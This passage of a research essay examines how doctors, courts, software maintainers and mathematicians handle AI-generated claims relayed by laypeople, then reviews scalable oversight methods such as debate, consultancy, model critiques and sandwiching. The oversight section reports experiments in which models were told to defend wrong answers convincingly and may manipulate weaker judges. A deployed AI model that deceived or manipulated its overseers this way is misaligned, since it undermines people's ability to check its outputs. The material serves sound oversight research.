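Most of the misled doctors would probably have caught the mistake soon. All but two of the 23 either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full heart trace, which would probably have revealed it. The effect may also be smaller than reported, because Meyer and colleagues stopped the trial of doctors early when the difference was already large, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overestimate effects. The published counts are consistent with a true drop in accuracy of about 9 to 51 percentage points.

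These results also let us estimate how much an expert's agreement should raise our confidence in a suggestion. Suppose half the relayed diagnoses are right. The students were right 94% of the time after a correct suggestion and repeated a wrong one 60% of the time, so a student's agreement would raise the chance that the suggestion is right from 50% to only 61%. A doctor's agreement would raise it to about 78% if doctors accept correct suggestions 95% of the time, which the trial did not test.

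Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, did not find that wrong suggestions led medical interns into error. They gave 39 Dutch interns six fictional referral letters from a family doctor. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one and two suggested none. The interns scored an average of 57% with a correct suggestion, 51% with a wrong one and 46% with none. The differences in score, confidence and time taken were not statistically significant.

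The interns did consider fewer alternatives when the letter suggested a diagnosis. They listed 1.85 on average without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. Staal and colleagues think this could matter later, because a doctor who has already considered another diagnosis can return to it more easily if the illness takes an unexpected course.

A null result from 39 people does not rule out some harm. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that wrong suggestions did not lower accuracy by 30 points but could have lowered it by 10. Results for single cases vary widely. For a twisted ovary, 2 of 12 interns were right without a suggestion and 6 of 12 with the correct one. For heart failure, all 12 were right without a suggestion, but only 11 of 16 were right when the letter named it. A correct suggestion seems unlikely to make interns less accurate,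 so most of this variation is probably chance.

Checking a claim can itself bias a doctor's later diagnoses. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which residents (doctors in specialist training) judged the accuracy of a Wikipedia page about a disease and then diagnosed patients. In cases that only resembled that disease, the residents were right 56% of the time, compared with 70% when the page had been about something else. The Sichuan trial found no such carry-over from patients who used a chatbot to other patients, but few patients in the trial used one.

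### Why a list can help when one suggestion harms

Suggestions can also make doctors more accurate. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, asked 297 family doctors in England to diagnose nine simulated patients. In each case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. One group worked unaided and was right 63% of the time. Another group saw a list of possible diagnoses (17 on average) before asking any questions and was right 69% of the time (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The doctors who saw the list did not ask for more information or take longer than the unaided group.

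A third group saw a similar list only after giving a diagnosis. They were right 65% of the time, which was not reliably better than doctors working unaided. Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that doctors form a first idea within seconds and become less open to others as they gather information to test it. A chatbot's suggestion, right or wrong, should therefore influence the doctor more if the patient mentions it at the start of the visit than at the end.

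The correct diagnosis was always on the list, so this trial shows only the effect of a list that includes it. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) then tested a working version of the tool with 34 family doctors and actors playing patients, and accuracy improved again.

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, tried to find out why such lists work. In three online experiments with family doctors, the lists had no clear and consistent effect on the doctors' reasoning. In one experiment, doctors who saw a list rated neutral facts as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis (5.8 out of 10, against 5.5 without a list). Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that finding their own diagnosis on the list reassured these doctors. But all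 the doctors had to write down a diagnosis before seeing the list, so it was more like the late list that had not helped in the earlier trial. The doctors' confidence mattered more than the list. More confident doctors asked for less information and changed their minds less often.

The main results look contradictory side by side:

| Experiment | Who diagnosed | What they received | Right without it | Right with it |
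|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Doctors | One wrong diagnosis | 95% | 65% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Students | One wrong diagnosis | 92% | 27% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Students | One correct diagnosis | 92% | 94% |
| Staal and colleagues | Interns | One wrong diagnosis | 46% | 51% |
| Staal and colleagues | Interns | One correct diagnosis | 46% | 57% |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues (2014) | Family doctors | A list that included the correct diagnosis | 63% | 69% |

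The wrong suggestions came from a family doctor both in Basel and in the Dutch experiment, so the source's standing can't explain why they did harm only in Basel. Experience doesn't explain the difference well either. Staal and colleagues suggest that their interns resisted the wrong suggestions because beginners reason more deliberately, but the Basel students were also beginners and did worst of all.

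A better explanation is how the participants got their information. The Dutch interns had a complete letter and no time limit. In Basel, participants had to question a patient within a few minutes, and someone who was already thinking about an embolism might never ask whether the pain spread to the arm. If so, a wrong suggestion misleads experts mainly by changing which facts they look for. None of these experiments separately varied the time limit or the way participants got information, so this remains a guess.

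The number of suggestions probably matters too. A list of 17 diagnoses in random order reminds doctors of possibilities without pushing them towards one. Participants in the Oxford trial listed fewer conditions than the chatbots had suggested. A lay user may therefore reduce a short list that might have helped the doctor to the kind of single suggestion that misled people in Basel.

How often a single suggestion must be right to do more good than harm depends on how hard the case is. In Basel, a wrong suggestion lowered the doctors' accuracy by 30 points. A right one could have raised it by at most 5, because they were already right 95% of the time. In a case that easy, suggestions would have to be right at least 86% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. If a right suggestion helped as much as a wrong one hurt, which is more plausible in a hard case, they would need to be right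 only half the time. In the Oxford trial, 38.7% of the conditions that chatbot users wrote down were correct. These figures come from very different experiments, so they only illustrate the trade-off, but they suggest that patients' single suggestions help most where the doctor is likely to be wrong.

### Dismissing a correct claim

Dismissal is hard to study because doctors who dismiss a correct claim usually make no record of doing so. The patient with radiating pain described earlier learned only from a second doctor that the chatbot's suggestion of shingles had been reasonable. To measure dismissal, researchers would have to keep the claim the same and vary who makes it. Burtch's registered experiment should do this, but it can show wrongful dismissal only if the suggested diagnosis is correct.

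The evidence so far is indirect. In Kwakernaak and colleagues' survey, the few negative responses patients got to their web findings were mainly warnings that information on the internet isn't always correct and that laypeople shouldn't diagnose themselves. Both warnings are about the source, and a doctor could give them just as easily when the patient was right.

The oxycodone experiment shows that a claim can make a doctor suspicious of the person who brings it. Of the doctors who heard the remark about the leftover pill, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of those who didn't hear it. Fischer and colleagues report that the suspicious doctors were about as likely as the rest to prescribe oxycodone (9% would have, against 11%).

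That comparison is misleading because doctors who had not heard the remark almost never prescribed oxycodone, and most of the suspicious doctors had heard it, compared with only about half of the rest. Based on the published counts, among doctors who heard the remark, at most 2 of the 20 suspicious ones (10%) would have prescribed oxycodone, compared with at least 17 of the other 76 (22%). The difference could easily be chance, but suspicion may have made doctors refuse. Refusing a strong opioid will often be right, but a doctor who refuses out of suspicion may undertreat someone in real pain.

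Many doctors considered whether the patient was seeking drugs, then rejected the idea or remained unsure. Most explained that the patient seemed truthful and his story fitted. One mentioned that the patient had said he was a vice president. A patient's manner may help doctors judge whether the pain is real, but it is much less useful for judging whether a chatbot's diagnosis is right.

A doctor's reaction to the patient can also affect the diagnosis. Schmidt and colleagues summarise two experiments in which residents read the same case with either a neutral patient or a disruptive one (for example, aggressive, distrustful or contemptuous). In both, diagnostic accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for disruptive patients (54% against 64%, and 41% against 51%). Doctors who feel that a patient is using a chatbot to challenge them may react similarly, and the patient could get a worse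 diagnosis even if the chatbot was right. No experiment covered here tested this directly.

How much harm it does to dismiss an AI's claims depends on how accurate they are. Schmidt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the cases from five experiments with 265 residents, and it was about as accurate as the residents were. Most of the residents were in their first two years of training, and the cases were short written summaries that included the test results, so this was not a comparison with experienced doctors in a clinic. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current model given the same full summaries would probably be more accurate than those residents, in which case ignoring its answer would do more harm than ignoring GPT-4's.

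But patients rarely pass on an answer based on a full summary. Suppose doctors miss 37% of diagnoses, as the unaided family doctors in Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial did, and patients' suggestions are right 39% of the time, about the Oxford rate. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, about one patient in seven would bring a correct diagnosis that the doctor was going to miss. The real share is probably lower, because cases that are hard for the doctor are often hard for the chatbot too. A doctor who dismissed every suggestion would lose these patients' help but would also avoid the more numerous wrong suggestions.

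### AI checkers can be swayed too

A model that checks patients' claims can be misled by them, even though it would not feel insulted. In 2023, Ziaei and Schmidgall found that language models answered medical questions less accurately when the patient in the question offered a wrong self-diagnosis.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar weakness in a set of cases to which they had added facts that pointed to the wrong disease. A patient with stomach cancer, for example, had taken anti-inflammatory drugs for years and had a father with a stomach ulcer, which made an ulcer look likely. Such details lowered the residents' accuracy from 54% to 39% when they came at the start of the case and to 44% when they came at the end. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 58% to 25% and 34%, respectively.

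GPT-4 also did worse when the case described a disruptive patient. Schmidt and colleagues think it may have treated the behaviour as a symptom. Across the cases with misleading details or disruptive patients, its accuracy fell by an average of 21 points, and the residents' by 12. Statistical tests did not show a clear difference between GPT-4 and the residents, and the five experiments included only 42 cases in total.

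Having just assessed a similar case or a Wikipedia page lowered the residents' accuracy by about 15 points but didn't change GPT-4's. GPT-4 seems to have been misled only by information it treated as part of the case. But a patient's relayed claim usually is part of the case, because the patient mentions it along with the symptoms.

These models are now outdated, and a current model may well reject an obviously wrong self-diagnosis that GPT-4 would have accepted. But the 2026 test of ChatGPT Health described earlier suggests that the weakness has not disappeared, since the opinions of family and friends still swayed its advice in borderline cases. That test didn't cover patients' self-diagnoses, and ChatGPT Health was advising patients, not checking another model's claim. Still, borderline cases are where a checker has the least other evidence to weigh against a confident remark.

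## Does the same thing happen outside medicine?

Judges, software maintainers and mathematicians also receive AI claims from people who can't judge those claims. These experts usually get the model's own text, so they miss less than a doctor does when a patient describes a chatbot's answer from memory. Their bigger problem is volume, because anyone can send a model's text to any number of experts, while a patient gets one appointment at a time.

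Four features seem to affect how well the experts cope: whether the sender is penalized for a false claim, whether the expert may refuse to look at it, whether the expert sees the model's text or a paraphrase, and how easily the expert can test the claim.

### Courts

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of new cases each year had a party without a lawyer. The share reached 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers, whose cases roughly doubled from about 19,700 a year to 39,200. Many of these plaintiffs may not otherwise have sued, since the number of cases with lawyers didn't fall.

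AI is the most obvious explanation for the increase, which is concentrated in areas like civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is much of the work. There is almost no increase in patent and securities cases. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found a similar pattern, with a rise of only 0.5 percentage points in intellectual property and a fall in social security appeals, where lawyers work for capped fees. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before chatbots, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They stress that they can't prove AI caused the surge, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time.

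AI use may be even more common in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

Federal courts have more work because there are more self-represented cases and more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) per case. By mid-2025, these cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before chatbots. Entries per case rose by 38%, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by about 87%. The cases did not end any sooner. Levy told MLex that people without lawyers still very rarely win (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

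The best-known errors in AI-written filings are citations of court cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had 712 entries in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and more than 2,000 by November 2026 (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, so legal training doesn't guarantee that someone has checked.

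Nobody seems to have counted who finds the fake citations. Bloomberg Law reports that opposing lawyers often do and that judges sometimes do. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for mistakes, which nobody in a doctor's consulting room has, but they miss things too. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges themselves noticed at least three citations to apparently fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief, and ten more citations that misrepresented the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them.

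This work can be expensive. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm, which had discovered their fake citations. People without lawyers seldom pay anything like that. Charlotin's database listed 30 decisions about self-represented litigants from 13 to 26 January 2026. Courts warned 15 of these litigants and ordered only two to pay, one of them $500. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) describes similar leniency in New York. Leniency is understandable when people didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, but it also means that the sender has little to lose.

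We can't tell from the database how many fakes get through. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the database's American total at 1,058 at the start of June 2026. About 60% of those cases, or roughly 630 over three years, involved self-represented litigants. If even a tenth of the 41,490 self-represented federal cases filed in 2025 contained AI-written documents, that would be over 4,000 in one year, before counting state courts. Perhaps most of those documents cited no fake cases, since a complaint may cite few cases. Or perhaps courts overlooked the fakes, or saw them and didn't mention them in writing.

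Better models have not reliably solved the problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of fake citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If each citation in a brief has the same independent chance of being fake, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and current models may do better, especially if they look cases up.

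Anyone can use a free online database to check in a minute or so whether a case exists. Other errors take much longer to find. Hicks points out that it takes a careful read to discover that a real case doesn't support the argument, and that only a lawyer who knows the client's case would notice that a brief concedes a point the client didn't need to give up. Automated checking helps only partly. Liu and colleagues' best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors they had planted, but judging by its published scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

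### Open-source software

Volunteers maintain much of the software that other programs depend on, and many projects invite the public to report security flaws. One is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July about 20% of that year's reports were what he called AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability.

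Three or four members of the seven-person team worked on each report, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. Even at half an hour each, that is 30 to 40 hours of work for every genuine vulnerability. Stenberg also described an emotional toll, and noted that some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. Many senders seemed to believe they were helping.

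In May 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison, curl began asking people submitting reports whether they had used AI, and immediately banning anyone who sent slop. Stenberg said at the time that the team had not seen a single valid report made with AI's help. The bans did little, because a banned sender could open a new account. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but this hardly mattered to newcomers. By mid-2025, curl had paid more than $90,000 in rewards for 81 vulnerabilities. It stopped offering rewards on 1 February 2026.

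Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, written in April 2026, Stenberg says that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI. Almost every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who hoped for easy money, but better models probably matter more, since maintainers of about 30 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. By the time Stenberg spoke at a conference in early 2026, AI tools were already finding flaws that other tools had missed (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026).

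Better reports increased the total workload. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that by May he was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each report still took three or four people half an hour, the work per genuine vulnerability had fallen to roughly 10 to 13 hours, but the weekly total had risen from 3 or 4 hours in early 2025 to at least 10, not counting fixes. A team also has to act on correct reports, whereas it can skim or reject junk. In late October 2026, curl began asking people to report less serious flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them.

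These figures include a published estimate of how many relayed claims are right, which the medical research lacks. That estimate tripled in just nine months. But we don't know how many of the senders were non-experts. Some were professional security researchers, and their share may have grown as the reports improved.

### Mathematics and science

An amateur's AI-written proof can be right. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that in April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Price didn't know the problem's history, but the answer looked right to him. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts.

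The proof was correct, and it used a method that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of problem. But Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to solve the problem himself, said the raw text was quite poor and took an expert to understand. He and Terence Tao of UCLA have since written a shorter version.

Price could pass on the whole claim without understanding it because everything needed to judge the proof was on the page. A chatbot's answer doesn't include the patient's symptoms, and a litigant's account may be one-sided in ways a judge can't detect from a well-written complaint. Barreto also knew enough to tell a promising proof from a worthless one, so the experts didn't have to read everything that amateurs' chatbots produced.

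Someone passing on correct mathematics can still misdescribe it, for example by wrongly claiming that it is new. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had used "open" to mean only that he didn't know of a solution.

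Mathematicians may ignore an email from a stranger, but journals and preprint servers have to deal with what people submit. Journal editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. At arXiv, the main server where physicists and mathematicians share papers before peer review, the number of submissions held for closer review has risen even faster than the number rejected. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that this puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators.

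In 2026, arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Some will then have to pass peer review elsewhere before they can post again. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The rule also targets carelessness rather than error, so a false proof with real references would not trigger it.

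Moderators can instead filter submissions by who sent them. Data & Society criticises arXiv's reliance on university email addresses as a stand-in for credentials. Filtering this way would save time on average but would sometimes turn away someone like Price, and the same is true of a doctor taking only educated patients' findings seriously.

### Comparing the four settings

| | Cost to the sender of a false claim | May the expert refuse to look? | What the expert sees | Cost of testing the claim |
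|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Usually none | Can dismiss the claim, but still has to treat the patient | Usually a paraphrase or a request | Low if an examination or test settles it, otherwise high |
| Judge | Usually a warning, sometimes a fine | Can disregard a document, but not the whole case | Usually the model's text | A minute to look up a citation, much longer to judge an argument |
| curl maintainer | A ban that is easy to evade | Yes, but users stay at risk if the flaw is real | The model's text, often very long | 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's time |
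| Mathematician | None for an email, a year's suspension for careless text on arXiv | Yes | The model's text | Often hours or days of a specialist's time |

None of these settings reliably penalizes people for sending false claims. That mattered less when writing a plausible complaint or proof took days, because the effort put people off. Federal courts still charge $405 to file a case, but plaintiffs pay that whether their claims are true or false, and the fee hasn't prevented the surge.

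Experts who see the model's own text avoid part of the fidelity problem found in medicine. A curl maintainer can read what the model said, while the surgeon who was told to remove 30 lymph nodes had to guess. But the sender often can't answer questions about the text. The lawyer in the appeal described above could not explain how he had found his cases, and someone with no legal training would probably do no better. The expert also has more to read, as doctors did on a smaller scale with patients' printouts.

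Disclosing AI use seems to be less useful in these settings than in a clinic. When curl first asked reporters whether they had used AI, a yes was a strong sign of a bad report. Now nearly every report involves AI, so the maintainers learn almost nothing from a yes. Disclosure still helps a doctor, who can ask what the patient noticed before using the chatbot.

Nobody has run experiments in these fields like the ones on doctors, so we don't know whether a confident AI-written brief anchors a judge or whether maintainers dismiss correct reports because they look AI-written. The settings also differ in many ways besides the four in the table. Still, how easily a claim can be tested seems to matter most for catching errors. Courts catch fake cases, which anyone can look up, and curl's team could publish a success rate only because it can usually tell whether a reported flaw is real.

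### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can test a proof with far less work by having a computer check it. To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

This makes the lay intermediary largely irrelevant, because the expert doesn't need to know who sent the proof, whether they understood it or which model wrote it. If the sender accidentally deletes a line that the proof needs, the checker rejects the file, whereas a patient who leaves out a symptom still gives the doctor a plausible story. The expert does have to run the checker personally and confirm that the file doesn't assume the conclusion, but both are quick.

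The checker can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and Price's problem shows how easily the two could differ. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. He conjectured that the highest possible score falls towards one as the numbers in the set get larger. So for any small margin, one cut-off should work for all primitive sets. If all of a set's numbers are above that cut-off, its score should be less than one plus the margin.

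Someone could write the formal statement slightly differently, so that each primitive set may have its own cut-off and only its numbers above that cut-off count towards the score. This version is nearly trivial, because every primitive set has a finite score, and removing enough of its smaller numbers makes the remaining score as small as you like. Lean would accept a proof of it, and an amateur could then announce, in good faith but wrongly, that a computer had verified the solution to Erdős's problem.

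A mathematician can catch this mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If experts write the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof, a lay sender can't introduce the mistake. Neither precaution shows whether the result is new, as Weil's announcement claimed, or whether it matters. Mathematicians may also learn little from the proof until someone rewrites it, as Lichtman and Tao did with Price's.

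Software and law also have easy tests that check only part of a claim. AI-written bug reports now often come with a small program that reproduces the problem. A maintainer can run it and see the fault, but still has to judge whether the fault is a security risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with no outside reporter involved. The maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems but counted only five as vulnerabilities, after deciding to be stricter about minor ones. In law, looking up a citation confirms that a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

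## What do scalable oversight methods assume about how outputs reach the checker?

Nobody can put a diagnosis, or most legal arguments, into a form that Lean could check. For claims like these, scalable oversight researchers have designed methods that help a person or a weaker model judge a stronger model's outputs. In all of these methods, the judge reads the models' outputs directly.

### Debate

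Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models against each other:

1. Both models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner, so each model learns to make its own case and expose the other's errors.

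In an example from "AI safety via debate", two models are asked where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and settles its last point, instead of weighing everything for and against the two places. This works only if each model makes the best objection it can find, because then an unanswered point probably has no good answer.

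The outcome also depends on who chooses the point in dispute. In an example adapted from Irving and colleagues, a model says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can test only one number. The model must also say how many of these primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If only one half was wrong each time, someone picking halves at random would have about a one in a million chance of reaching the number the model got wrong. Someone who wanted the claim to pass could always avoid the error by picking the correct half.

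Irving and colleagues prove that, when debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time computations (those that stay manageable as the question gets longer) can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Human judges don't fit this formal description, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

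The original proof for debate assumes the honest model can do an exponential amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest model needs to do only a polynomial amount. In one, the verifier checks only the step that the opponent challenges.

The claim also has to stay fixed. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% of the time if it didn't. A user who rewords a claim on the way to an expert can change it without noticing.

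Early evidence from human judges was encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people, mostly experienced student debaters, argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as verbatim. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges did equally well with both methods.

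More recent studies use AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, and that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries to 57.6% afterwards.

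### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to find out what the opponent adds in a debate. The judge sees a question and two possible answers. One expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge questions the consultant for as long as seems useful and then decides. In 52% of the cases where the judge was wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

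Most chatbot users are in a similar position. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, and 9% when the researchers also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the judge was a smaller model.

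Haiku did much worse on a harder exam, even though Sonnet was now trying to answer correctly. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a revision, and only 25% of the right ones. On the same exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. So questioning a model helps only if the judge can make use of the replies.

Letting a weak judge question a model can do harm. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measured how much more a judge believes a model when the model argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. On school maths problems, this difference was smaller when the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could question the model than when it only read one argument. They suspect that the conversation gave the model more chances to manipulate the judge.

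Of these set-ups, the one most like a relayed claim is "Propaganda", which has one argument and no questions. It rewarded truthful models no more than a set-up in which the judge heard no argument. However, GPT-4o-mini is a poor substitute for a doctor, and the experiment used only 100 questions.

### Critiques written by models

In a simpler method, one model answers a question and another critiques the answer. The judge then reads the question, the answer and the critique. Earlier studies found that such critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. The judge can't tell real flaws from invented ones without seeing the answer.

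*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most informative current test. A strong model attempted a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from catching wrong ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

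In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge also stopped checking. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues suggest that such judges treated the critique as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify, but they present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

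A doctor can easily end up treating a relayed claim as testimony too. "ChatGPT says it could be shingles" gives the doctor no reasoning to check, so the doctor must either decide how much to trust the source or make the diagnosis independently.

A critique may also anchor the people who read it. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread could be chance, but anchoring would also produce it.

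### Experiments in which non-experts supervise a model

In sandwiching, researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model however they like, without help from experts, until they are confident in the results. Experts grade those results only afterwards. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example from Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the design. The example asks whether a group of non-clinicians could get a model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

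Their own experiment was simpler and used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so it needed no expert graders. On exam questions from many fields, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone scored at most 66%. On questions about a long story that they had five minutes to read, people scored 49% alone and 77% with help, while the model alone scored at most 67%. The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided.

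Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and were less optimistic. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though people may have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from people who answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything its users know.

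Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users want software but can't fully specify it or check the result, and experts evaluate what the users end up with.

The non-expert in sandwiching has direct access to the model and makes the decision. An expert then grades the result against a known standard, without needing the user's account of what the model said. A lay intermediary, by contrast, passes a claim to an expert, who must decide based on whatever was passed on. Good sandwiching results would therefore show that people can get right answers out of a model, but not that they can pass on the grounds for those answers.

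The Oxford trial described earlier resembles sandwiching more than relaying, since participants used a model, reached their own conclusions and were marked against doctors' answers. They did far worse than the participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the Oxford participants had to name a condition themselves, while Bowman's only had to choose among four answers.

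### What a lay intermediary takes away

The methods make four assumptions between them, though none relies equally on all four:

| | Debate | Consultancy | Model-written critique | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the checker see the whole output? | Yes, from both sides | Yes | Yes, with the critique | Yes, the non-expert does |
| Can the checker question the model? | In some versions | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
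| Does the checker hear an opposing case? | Yes | No | Yes, if the critic disagrees | Only by asking for one |
| Who chooses what to check? | Researchers choose the question, and the opponent picks the disputed point | Researchers choose the question, and the judge picks what to ask | Researchers choose the answer, and the critic picks the flaw | Researchers choose the task, and the non-expert picks what to ask |

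*The whole output.* Elasky and colleagues note that debate outperforms consultancy by less when the judge can read the source text, which suggests that debate helps partly by giving the judge evidence. A doctor who can examine the patient is like a judge with the source text, so the doctor loses less by seeing only part of the output.

An expert who hears a relayed claim can question the user but not the model. The user may remember more of the answer than they passed on, but usually can't explain why the model ruled something out. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or just after changing sides, before the debaters could respond. The expert also has to decide before the model can respond, unless the user can reopen the chat.

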